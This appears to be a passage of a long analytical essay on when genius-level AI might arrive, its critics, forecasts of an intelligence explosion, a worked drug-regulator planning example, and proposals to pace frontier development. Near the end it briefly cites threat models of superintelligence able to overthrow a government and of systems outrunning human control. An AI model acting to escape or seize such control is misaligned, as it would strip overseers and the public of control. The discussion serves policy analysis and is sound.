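The same report says that by February 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks even in METR's enlarged set. METR has since added longer tasks. That works for as long as people can do them, but paying experts for weeks of work is expensive, and METR already estimates how long some tasks take people instead of measuring it.

A more basic problem is that human time doesn't measure difficulty. A horizon describes how much work a model can do on its own, and a long task isn't necessarily a hard one. A clerk needs years to enter a million records, while a great mathematician may need only an afternoon for a step that nobody else would ever take. A problem that no person has solved has no human time, so the invariant subspace problem, which Claude settled in December, can't be placed on METR's chart. The trend could therefore continue smoothly to tasks of a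 month or a year without showing whether models had become better than the best people at anything.

Other measures have their own distortions. By Ord's relationship, the sixfold gain that better algorithms bring in a year cuts a model's error by only about 9 percent, while METR's horizon grows about tenfold over the same year. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as degrees of temperature do, so nobody can say whether "true" ability is growing exponentially or stalling. A gradual slowdown near the genius level would therefore be hard to recognise, though a complete stop would show up on any scale that extends above that level.

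Chess ratings kept working after programs passed the best players because the programs could play one another. The nearest equivalent in AI research is to give two systems the same chips and the same goal and compare what they achieve, as *TasteVal* does with models and human experts. Such a score is not capped at the human level. Each time the companies finish a new model, they could also run it and their older models on the same research problem and publish the difference in results.

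## Doubts that genius-level AI is coming

Amodei and Greenblatt both assume that genius-level AI will arrive. Several prominent critics doubt it, for largely unrelated reasons. Some think today's systems lack an ability that every great scientist has, while others reject the idea of a genius level altogether. Most of them made their case before AI began solving famous mathematical problems in the second half of 2026, so their predictions can be checked against those results.

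### Answering questions and asking them

Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf (2025) answers Amodei's essay with a story about himself. At school he could guess what the examiners would ask and always got top marks. As a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher whose only new ideas were useless variations on what was already in books.

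Wolf concludes that great scientists are not just very good students. Copernicus rejected what the scholars of his day believed, and Einstein assumed that light has the same speed for every observer, which defies common sense. Wolf thinks language models resemble the good student he used to be. Companies train them to be obliging assistants and test them on questions with known answers, so on current trends he expects "a country of yes-men on servers".

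Wolf was fairly sure that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he said in advance that this would not change his mind, because the proof would still answer somebody else's question. To match Einstein, he said, AI would have to found a new area of mathematics. Fortune (2025) reports his comparison with Go, where mastering the game is impressive but inventing it is the bigger challenge. Because he set this standard in 2025, the proofs of 2026 don't refute his main claim, and he can't fairly be accused of changing the standard to dismiss them.

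Wolf also made a smaller claim, that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. This no longer holds, because they have since done so repeatedly in mathematics. CRISPR gene editing, one of his examples of a paradigm shift, also depended largely on a connection, the recognition that a bacterial defence could be used to edit genes. AI has become good at matching known mechanisms to unmet needs in this way, so the breakthroughs beyond its reach are probably fewer than Wolf thought.

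His doubt about AI's ability to ask good questions remains. The astrophysicist Adam Frank points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. People also still set the agenda and make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Ord sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

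Companies have hardly asked AI to found a new field. OpenAI, for example, gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems. It would also be hard to tell whether a model had succeeded. In a June 2026 interview by Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough. If a model had posed a great question in October, mathematicians might not recognise its importance for decades.

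### Models that know only the past

Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about. Epoch AI ran a similar test, asking models for a new training method, and their proposals fell well short of the one humans had devised. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious version, training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity.

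Several teams have since tried to build such models, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a *Nature* article, describes the results. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about experiments that had puzzled physicists at the time. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books without making sense of the phenomena.

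These failures are weak evidence about leading models. One researcher working alone has far fewer chips than a company, and the text that survives from before 1900 is a small fraction of what a leading model learns from. Another team limited its training data to text dated no later than 1930, but its model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some documents in the archives were misdated. A success would therefore be suspect too, since the model might have learned the answer from later text.

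An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues is more informative because it needed no old books. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it learned a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. This supports Lerchner's abstraction barrier, since the model had the observations but did not form the concept that unites them. However, the model learned only orbits. A leading language model could write a program to fit equations to the same data, which is closer to what a physicist would do.

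Mullainathan thinks AI can come up with new concepts. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced small new abstractions. But the disproof also drew on ideas already in the literature, and he sees nothing in it like Einstein's leap.

### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint statement about AI. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that it came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. Terence Tao (2026), one of the medallists, posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In it, they accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields, but they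 call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign that understanding had grown, because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI supplies the answer without this process, a solved problem no longer shows that anyone understands more, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The medallists also worry about credit for earlier work, and about students, whose training develops the ability to ask new questions. Losing that ability would matter more if Wolf is right that AI can't ask good questions.

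Part of their warning came true over the next two months, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in a form that nobody could read, though Claude's paper in December ran to only five pages. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medallists' objections will not age well. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb.

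The medallists' argument is compatible with AI reaching genius level. It implies that mathematics, as they define it, can progress only as fast as people learn. Human learning would then limit the field much as cell growth limits biology, which is a reason to expect AI to have a limited effect on mathematics. This limit doesn't apply to someone who wants only correct theorems, for use in engineering for example.

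### Language and the physical world

Yann LeCun regards language models as a dead end, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In his view, then, they will not lead to a population of geniuses. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs.

In a talk in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that learning to predict the next word works well in programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. ITHome's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) gives his example that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that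 LeCun concluded that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions.

AMI Labs is therefore building world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change after an action. Its approach, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns to predict a summary of what will happen instead of every detail. When a glass falls off a table, for example, the summary would include that the glass will probably break, but not where each splinter will land, which nobody can predict.

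The mathematics results have not changed LeCun's view of language models. He said in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In November, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

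The joke is a fair answer to Wang, but it doesn't count against genius-level AI. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, and a scientist can win a Nobel Prize without being a good driver. The claim about replaying knowledge is also too strong. AI systems have tied with professional forecasters on questions about events that had not yet happened, so the answers can't have been in their training data. Mathematics and software are a large exception, because they make up most of AI research. A system confined to those two fields could still help build a successor that works in others.

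The remaining doubt is about fields that depend on handling physical things, which include much of experimental science. LeCun also has new evidence that a model's size is not all that matters. In October he and Randall Balestriero released a study in which, they say, a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*. LeCun has a company to promote, and a better internal picture is not the same as better performance. But if he is right, able AI may need fewer chips, which could bring it sooner once somebody finds the right method.

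### Newport's missing innovations

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology and work, makes a broader version of the same objection. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is possible, he thinks it is "many, many key technical innovations away" and that just making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

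Newport's best point is his objection to the usual reply that AI will find the missing innovations itself. He regards this reply as a way to avoid the technical details, since people who give it don't explain how to build the machine and only promise that another machine will know how. The experiments of 2026 give him some support. When Epoch AI asked models for an invention, they mostly recombined old methods.

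Newport doesn't name the missing innovations, so nobody can check how many have arrived. A reader replied that the best models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another reader dismissed such tests as checks of knowledge, and Newport's position gives no way to settle the disagreement. He also doesn't discuss the mathematics results. His view would be easier to test if he named something he expects language models to still be unable to do in 2028.

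### Learning on the job

In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more specific doubt, drawing on Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error. Patel observes that companies build special practice environments to teach models to use Excel, a web browser or PowerPoint, whereas people pick up such tools on the job. He argues that a model with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing power for this, so the companies may be scaling up the wrong thing.

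Amodei granted that there is a puzzle, because a model reads trillions of words and no person does. He guessed that it doesn't matter, and gave three reasons:

- The environments are not meant to cover every skill. Early language models learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on anything else, and they began to generalise once they trained on the whole internet. He expects the same as companies widen the range of practice tasks.
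- People don't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. A model starts from random numbers, so its training has to do part of evolution's work as well as part of a person's education.
- A trained model learns quickly from whatever is in its context, the text it can take into account at once. He compared a million tokens of context to days or weeks of human learning.

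Patel wasn't satisfied, and asked why anyone builds the environments if models already learn so well from context. He added that his video editors learn over many months what he and his audience like. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't teach it to do better the way he would teach an employee.

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, while six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 20 times as long. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. But an editor also learns by making cuts and hearing what Patel thinks of them, and a longer context helps with that only if somebody records it. Amodei replied that coding agents have not needed to learn on the job, since they can read all of a company's code at once. Patel thinks programming is unusual because the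 code itself is a written record of past work.

Amodei gave a 90 percent chance of a population of genius-level AIs within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take one to three. The remaining 10 percent covers wars, corporate turmoil and his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. That last doubt is small, but it concerns the same ability that Wolf thinks is missing. Amodei also thought there was a good chance that companies would get AI to learn on the job within a year or two, a period that has not yet ended.

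### Patel's change of mind

Patel changed his conclusion in November but did not give up his doubt. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

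Patel accepts Ord's remark about powerful questions but draws the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offers a million dollars each, without being able to ask such questions. He then argues that the ability to solve thousands of well-defined problems matters more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want theories and care about most conjectures only because they may lead to one. AI companies want whatever makes a model better, and progress over the past 15 years has needed little new theory.

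His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A friend who works in AI thinks researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already discovered its main ingredient, attention, which lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text. A system that tirelessly tried combinations of published ideas might have invented it sooner.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still describes current AI as worse than people at almost everything. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects AI that is very good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems that learn as people do. On this view, current AI lacks that ability, but people don't have to work out for themselves how to provide it.

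Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that someone must first define the measure that AI researchers are to improve. She thinks most of the work is turning a vague aim into a target that a system can't cheat on. Patel suggests several such targets, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Both are reasonable, and the video game tests something close to what he finds missing. Another of his suggestions, discovering general relativity from texts written before 1700, has the same problems as the historical models.

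He also cites a study he funded, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without expertise in other fields. This partly answers Ho and Whitfill's worry that more AI researchers might not help if progress comes from data. It doesn't answer Wu's point about the tasks used in later training, which require someone who knows what a good legal brief or edit looks like.

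One person changing his mind is weak evidence, particularly since his reasons are public and others can weigh them directly. Patel's argument is also open to the objection that, in experiments, agents have done badly at open-ended research. He would reply that a company can get very far on well-defined research alone, but nobody has yet tested this over several generations of models.

### Intelligence and power

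Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the question is well posed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They reject the idea that intelligence is a ladder with mice near the bottom, Einstein higher up and superintelligence at the top, because skill at one task is too weak a guide to skill at another. They prefer to ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People have gained power mainly through technology, with almost no change in their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system gains power when people deploy it and give it access to things, at a pace set by institutions.

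The results of 2026 support their view that abilities don't fall on a single ladder. A company's best model can settle a decades-old problem in mathematics while its other models do little better than chance at judging research proposals. Kapoor and other researchers added to this evidence when they had agents write papers that reviewers then rejected. But the definition of genius-level AI requires only a list of fields and a way to tell, for each one, whether AI matches the top experts. That is hard to tell in some fields, but the fields don't have to share a scale.

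The record on deployment is more mixed. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from almost nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to 10 billion in 2025. Few technologies have found paying customers that quickly. Amodei agreed that large companies take time to adopt AI because lawyers and security staff have to approve it. He expects adoption to be fast but not instant. But revenue only measures what customers pay, and Patel asked why the world wasn't yet seeing a flood of new software. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deployment sets the pace is still plausible, though their comparison with electricity probably makes that pace too slow.

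### Doubting the premise and agreeing about the rest

People can hold any of these doubts without taking a view on what genius-level AI would do. Wolf, for example, agrees with Amodei that rare breakthroughs account for most scientific progress, so he would have little reason to object to Amodei's compressed century if a data centre really held a million Einsteins. Narayanan and Kapoor would object more strongly than they do now, because on their view even a million Einsteins would have to wait for hospitals, courts and companies to change.

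How suddenly a critic should expect genius-level AI to arrive also depends on what the critic thinks is missing. If it is a method of learning, as Patel believes, the company that finds it can give it to every copy of a model at once. Because these systems already know far more than any person, they could then pass the genius level very quickly. So a doubter who agrees with Patel has reason to side with Greenblatt. If it is experience of the physical world, as LeCun believes, systems might have to gather it slowly, through robots and sensors. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, in one field after another, and rules out a sudden superhuman AI. This puts him nearer to Amodei on speed, though Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he calls Amodei "completely deluded" about the dangers.

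Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50 percent. Despite this difference, they agreed that either figure is high enough that governments need a plan.

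## How long genius level might last and what the milestone is good for

A government planning for genius-level AI needs to estimate how long such systems would remain the most capable ones. If that were ten years, officials could write rules for that period. If a much stronger generation followed within six months, the rules would be out of date before a parliament had voted on them. Researchers have asked experts versions of this question for more than a decade, and the experts have never agreed.

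### Forecasts of the interval

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. If it existed, the median respondent estimated a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. These periods start when AI matches a typical worker, so they include the time it would need to reach genius level.

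In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a much larger survey. One question presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, its improvements would speed up technology, including AI itself, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered it thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the argument concerns technology as a whole, so someone who expects AI to improve explosively while laboratories stay slow, as Amodei's footnote suggests, would have to reject it.

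A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute addressed the question more directly. It asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times faster. This separates what happens after the milestone from when it arrives, though 18 people are too few to generalize from.

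The most detailed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a slightly stricter standard than genius-level AI.

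All of the forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow AI down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

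The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and from this they infer that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In their August model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings. But if the true speed-up is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives only about 1.2, which is less surprising.

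The group then tried several ways of extending the trend:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent progress in choosing good experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
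| Keep only those runs of the August model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out most of the further acceleration that automation would bring, so their forecasts may be too slow. The second and fourth also rely on what staff say about their own productivity, which may make their forecasts too fast. Only the last method models how automation would change the pace, and that model had just failed to predict the speed-up.

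Those dates don't give the length of the interval, so the update uses a toy model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence is about a year away if better software alone can sustain an explosion. The superhuman researcher would have to appear within that year, only months before superintelligence. An earlier estimate by the same group was longer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029, and AI would be at genius level for only part of that time.

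Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is nearly as worried. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

### Erdil's longer view

Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo on 27 November, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he expects AI to keep improving before then. For 2027 he predicts systems that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

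He doubts that there will be a software intelligence explosion. The loop would have to keep running through many tenfold improvements before it fizzled out, and he thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that it would. He put the chance of one in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent in the debate Patel published. Kokotajlo, who put it above 50 percent, thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

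If Erdil is right, ability would grow roughly as fast as companies could add chips and data. AI might stay near the genius level for years, or it might reach that level in some fields long before others, in which case there would be no single date when AI became as able as the greatest scientists.

His 20 percent is the chance that AI becomes good enough to automate research and that the loop then takes off, so it doesn't by itself imply a long interval. Someone who gives each step a chance of about 45 percent arrives at 20 percent, and so does someone who gives automation a 90 percent chance and the take-off 22 percent. Only the second person should plan with any confidence for a long period at the genius level, since the first thinks that period probably won't have begun by 2029. Forecasters who want to help planners should publish the two probabilities separately.

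### How far to trust the forecasts

Small changes in wording can change survey answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and even odds that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two events are not identical, but it is hard to explain a gap of 69 years between them. Researchers also mean different things by an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether and when one would happen. It defines an explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. In the growth models, exponential growth is only the borderline case, where r is 1.

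Forecasts have also changed a lot within one year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, with somewhat more confidence because of better methods. By November they had abandoned those dates. Updating quickly on evidence is good, but the size of the change shows that the uncertainty they stated in August was too narrow.

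Progress was slower in 2025 than *AI 2027* predicted, and faster in 2026 than the follow-up model predicted. Other forecasters have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, checked predictions against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts and Todd had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. If the same ratio held for longer predictions, "within a year" would mean one to three years.

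This record covers forecasts of how soon AI gains particular abilities. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens after AI matches the best researchers, because it hasn't happened. Skill at the first kind of forecast may not carry over to the second, which depends on quantities, such as returns to research effort, that nobody has measured well.

The recent forecasts are not independent either. Patel now also expects superintelligence by 2030, and Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents these and other revisions as responses to the METR report, and includes the views of many people who remain sceptical. If ten forecasters move their dates after reading one report, their revisions add little evidence beyond the report itself.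 And since Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative, most of the forecasters were relying on METR's judgement.

The forecasts don't justify planning around a particular interval, but well-informed people who disagree about much else take an interval of less than a year seriously. The lowest recent probability anyone in the debate gave for an intelligence explosion was 10 percent.

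### What the milestone would mark

If AI beyond the genius level has limited effect, the arrival of genius-level AI is a very useful milestone. The pace of science would rise when these systems started work and then stay roughly constant, no matter how much more capable later systems became. Governments could prepare for the compressed century that Amodei describes, and a budget or training programme would still suit conditions five years later.

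If AI keeps improving quickly and the effects follow, the genius-level stage will be brief. Amodei complained in June that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to a full population of geniuses. In the same amount of time, a country could go from having its first AI geniuses to having something far beyond them. An official who waited for proof that AI had matched the best experts in most fields would also lose months to testing and argument, and by then the proof would apply to an old model.

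AI might not reach genius level in every field until partway through the intelligence explosion, since companies could automate AI research while AI still lagged behind the best biologists and lawyers. Anyone who wanted early warning would then have to watch the automation of AI research instead.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could ask companies to report the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, how fast algorithms become more efficient, and how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They also cite one such indicator from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Such a figure depends on how the company sorts its tasks, but an outside auditor could check the sorting, which isn't possible for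 a company's secret answer to whether it would rather fire its researchers.

Once AI has passed people, the useful measure is how far ahead it is. "Better than the best experts" describes both a system slightly ahead and one far out of reach, but society would have to treat the two very differently.

If the doubters are right that genius-level AI isn't coming soon, the milestone is the wrong event to watch for. AI could transform programming and mathematics, and perhaps the search for new drugs, without matching top experts in most fields. A government that was saving its serious measures for genius-level AI would take none of them while these effects built up one field at a time.

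### Preparing a drug regulator

Suppose an agency reviews 50 new drug applications a year and would need three years to expand, because parliament has to change the law and reviewers need training. Suppose also that genius-level AI arrives in January 2030 and makes drug discovery ten times as productive, so that the agency eventually receives 500 applications a year. Its director has to decide whether to expand now or wait for the milestone.

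If extra intelligence has limited effect, waiting until the milestone to expand the agency works well, because the new drugs still have to go through trials. Even if better drugs cut the trials to four years, the wave of applications arrives in January 2034, a year after the agency is ready. Hospitals could probably cope with the trials too. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, so ten times as many of these drugs would need only two and a half times as many volunteers.

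Now suppose that much stronger AI follows within months, and that it finds early signs of benefit so reliable that a trial takes one year. The wave of applications arrives in January 2031, but the agency is not ready until January 2033. For two years it receives 450 more applications a year than it can review, so 900 drugs are left waiting. The agency's rules would also become outdated. A rule that accepted an AI's prediction of side effects only if a panel of experts could follow the reasoning might suit the first genius-level AI, but it would exclude better predictions from stronger AI.

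A more durable rule would depend on the AI's record rather than its level of ability. The agency could have companies submit predictions before each trial, then compare them with the results. If 190 of 200 predictions of a certain kind were right, the agency could shorten trials in which a wrong prediction would do little harm. This rule would work at any level of ability, and the agency could start collecting the predictions today.

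The assumption of shorter trials is the weakest part of this case. Chan and colleagues argue that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, specialised supply chains and regulation take time. If trials still took four years, the agency that waited would again be ready early, however fast AI itself improved. New biological threats could arrive sooner than the medicines, though. Chan and colleagues note that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. An agency might therefore need emergency procedures for vaccines long before it needed more reviewers for cancer drugs.

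Even if genius-level AI doesn't arrive in 2030, specialised systems might still get good at designing drugs. If they doubled the number of applications to 100 a year, the agency could review only 50 of them, even though the genius-level AI its director was waiting for had never been announced.

The number of drugs entering human trials would give the director a better signal than the milestone. Drugs enter trials years before anyone applies to sell them, and regulators already know the number because they usually have to permit each first trial. If the effects of AI were limited, a rise in that number would warn the agency four years ahead, and it would appear whether or not anyone had built genius-level AI. The warning would come too late only if trials shortened to a year.

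Preparing early guards against that case, and is worthwhile if the cost of being late, multiplied by the chance of a short interval, exceeds the cost of expanding now. With Kokotajlo's 50 percent, being late has to cost more than twice as much as expanding early, and with Erdil's 20 percent, more than five times as much. Both estimates are for an explosion in AI, and the chance of an explosion together with short trials is lower. If that chance were 5 percent, being late would have to cost more than twenty times as much. A queue of 900 useful medicines could well cost that much. The two forecasters would probably give the director the same advice, although they expect very different futures.

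### Limits that people choose

All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the number of signers at about 1,337, including the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

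The signers wanted the option to slow AI development later, not an immediate slowdown, which makes sense when forecasts are this uncertain. If Erdil is right, governments will have spent some money on inspection methods they hardly use, but if Kokotajlo is right, there will be no time to invent those methods once the acceleration has started. Clark calls slowing down a collective action problem, because each company may prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone. He also thinks some levels of intelligence may, for now, be too dangerous to reach.

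The AI Futures Project, whose members expect the intelligence explosion in 2027, goes further and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines support for two policies with different effects, since slowing would lengthen the time AI spends at each level, while stopping could keep it below the genius level.

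On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit in steps. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

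Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a model gives the actual next word an average probability of one in twenty (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that no company's model may go below until the companies agree to lower it.

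Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model that learns to prove theorems by trial and error may become far more able without predicting text any better. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more training of that kind. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, for instance by leaving certain kinds of text out of a model's training so that it scored worse on the agreed test.

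Kaplan's objection is serious, and it is hard to see a simple replacement. Capping the number of operations in a training run would not hold ability constant either. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after two years the same number of operations achieves what used to take 36 times as many. Genewein and colleagues' Evaluation Problem is an obstacle to regulating AI above the human level as well as to training it. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July statement, so their disagreement is about the tools it asked for.

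Rival countries would have to accept the limit too. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the idea a Cold War tactic. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that if a global treaty will be necessary, the United States should stop antagonising China. Christiano argues that unless companies first secure their models and research secrets, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion. American companies could then no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their models going wrong. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they have that security.

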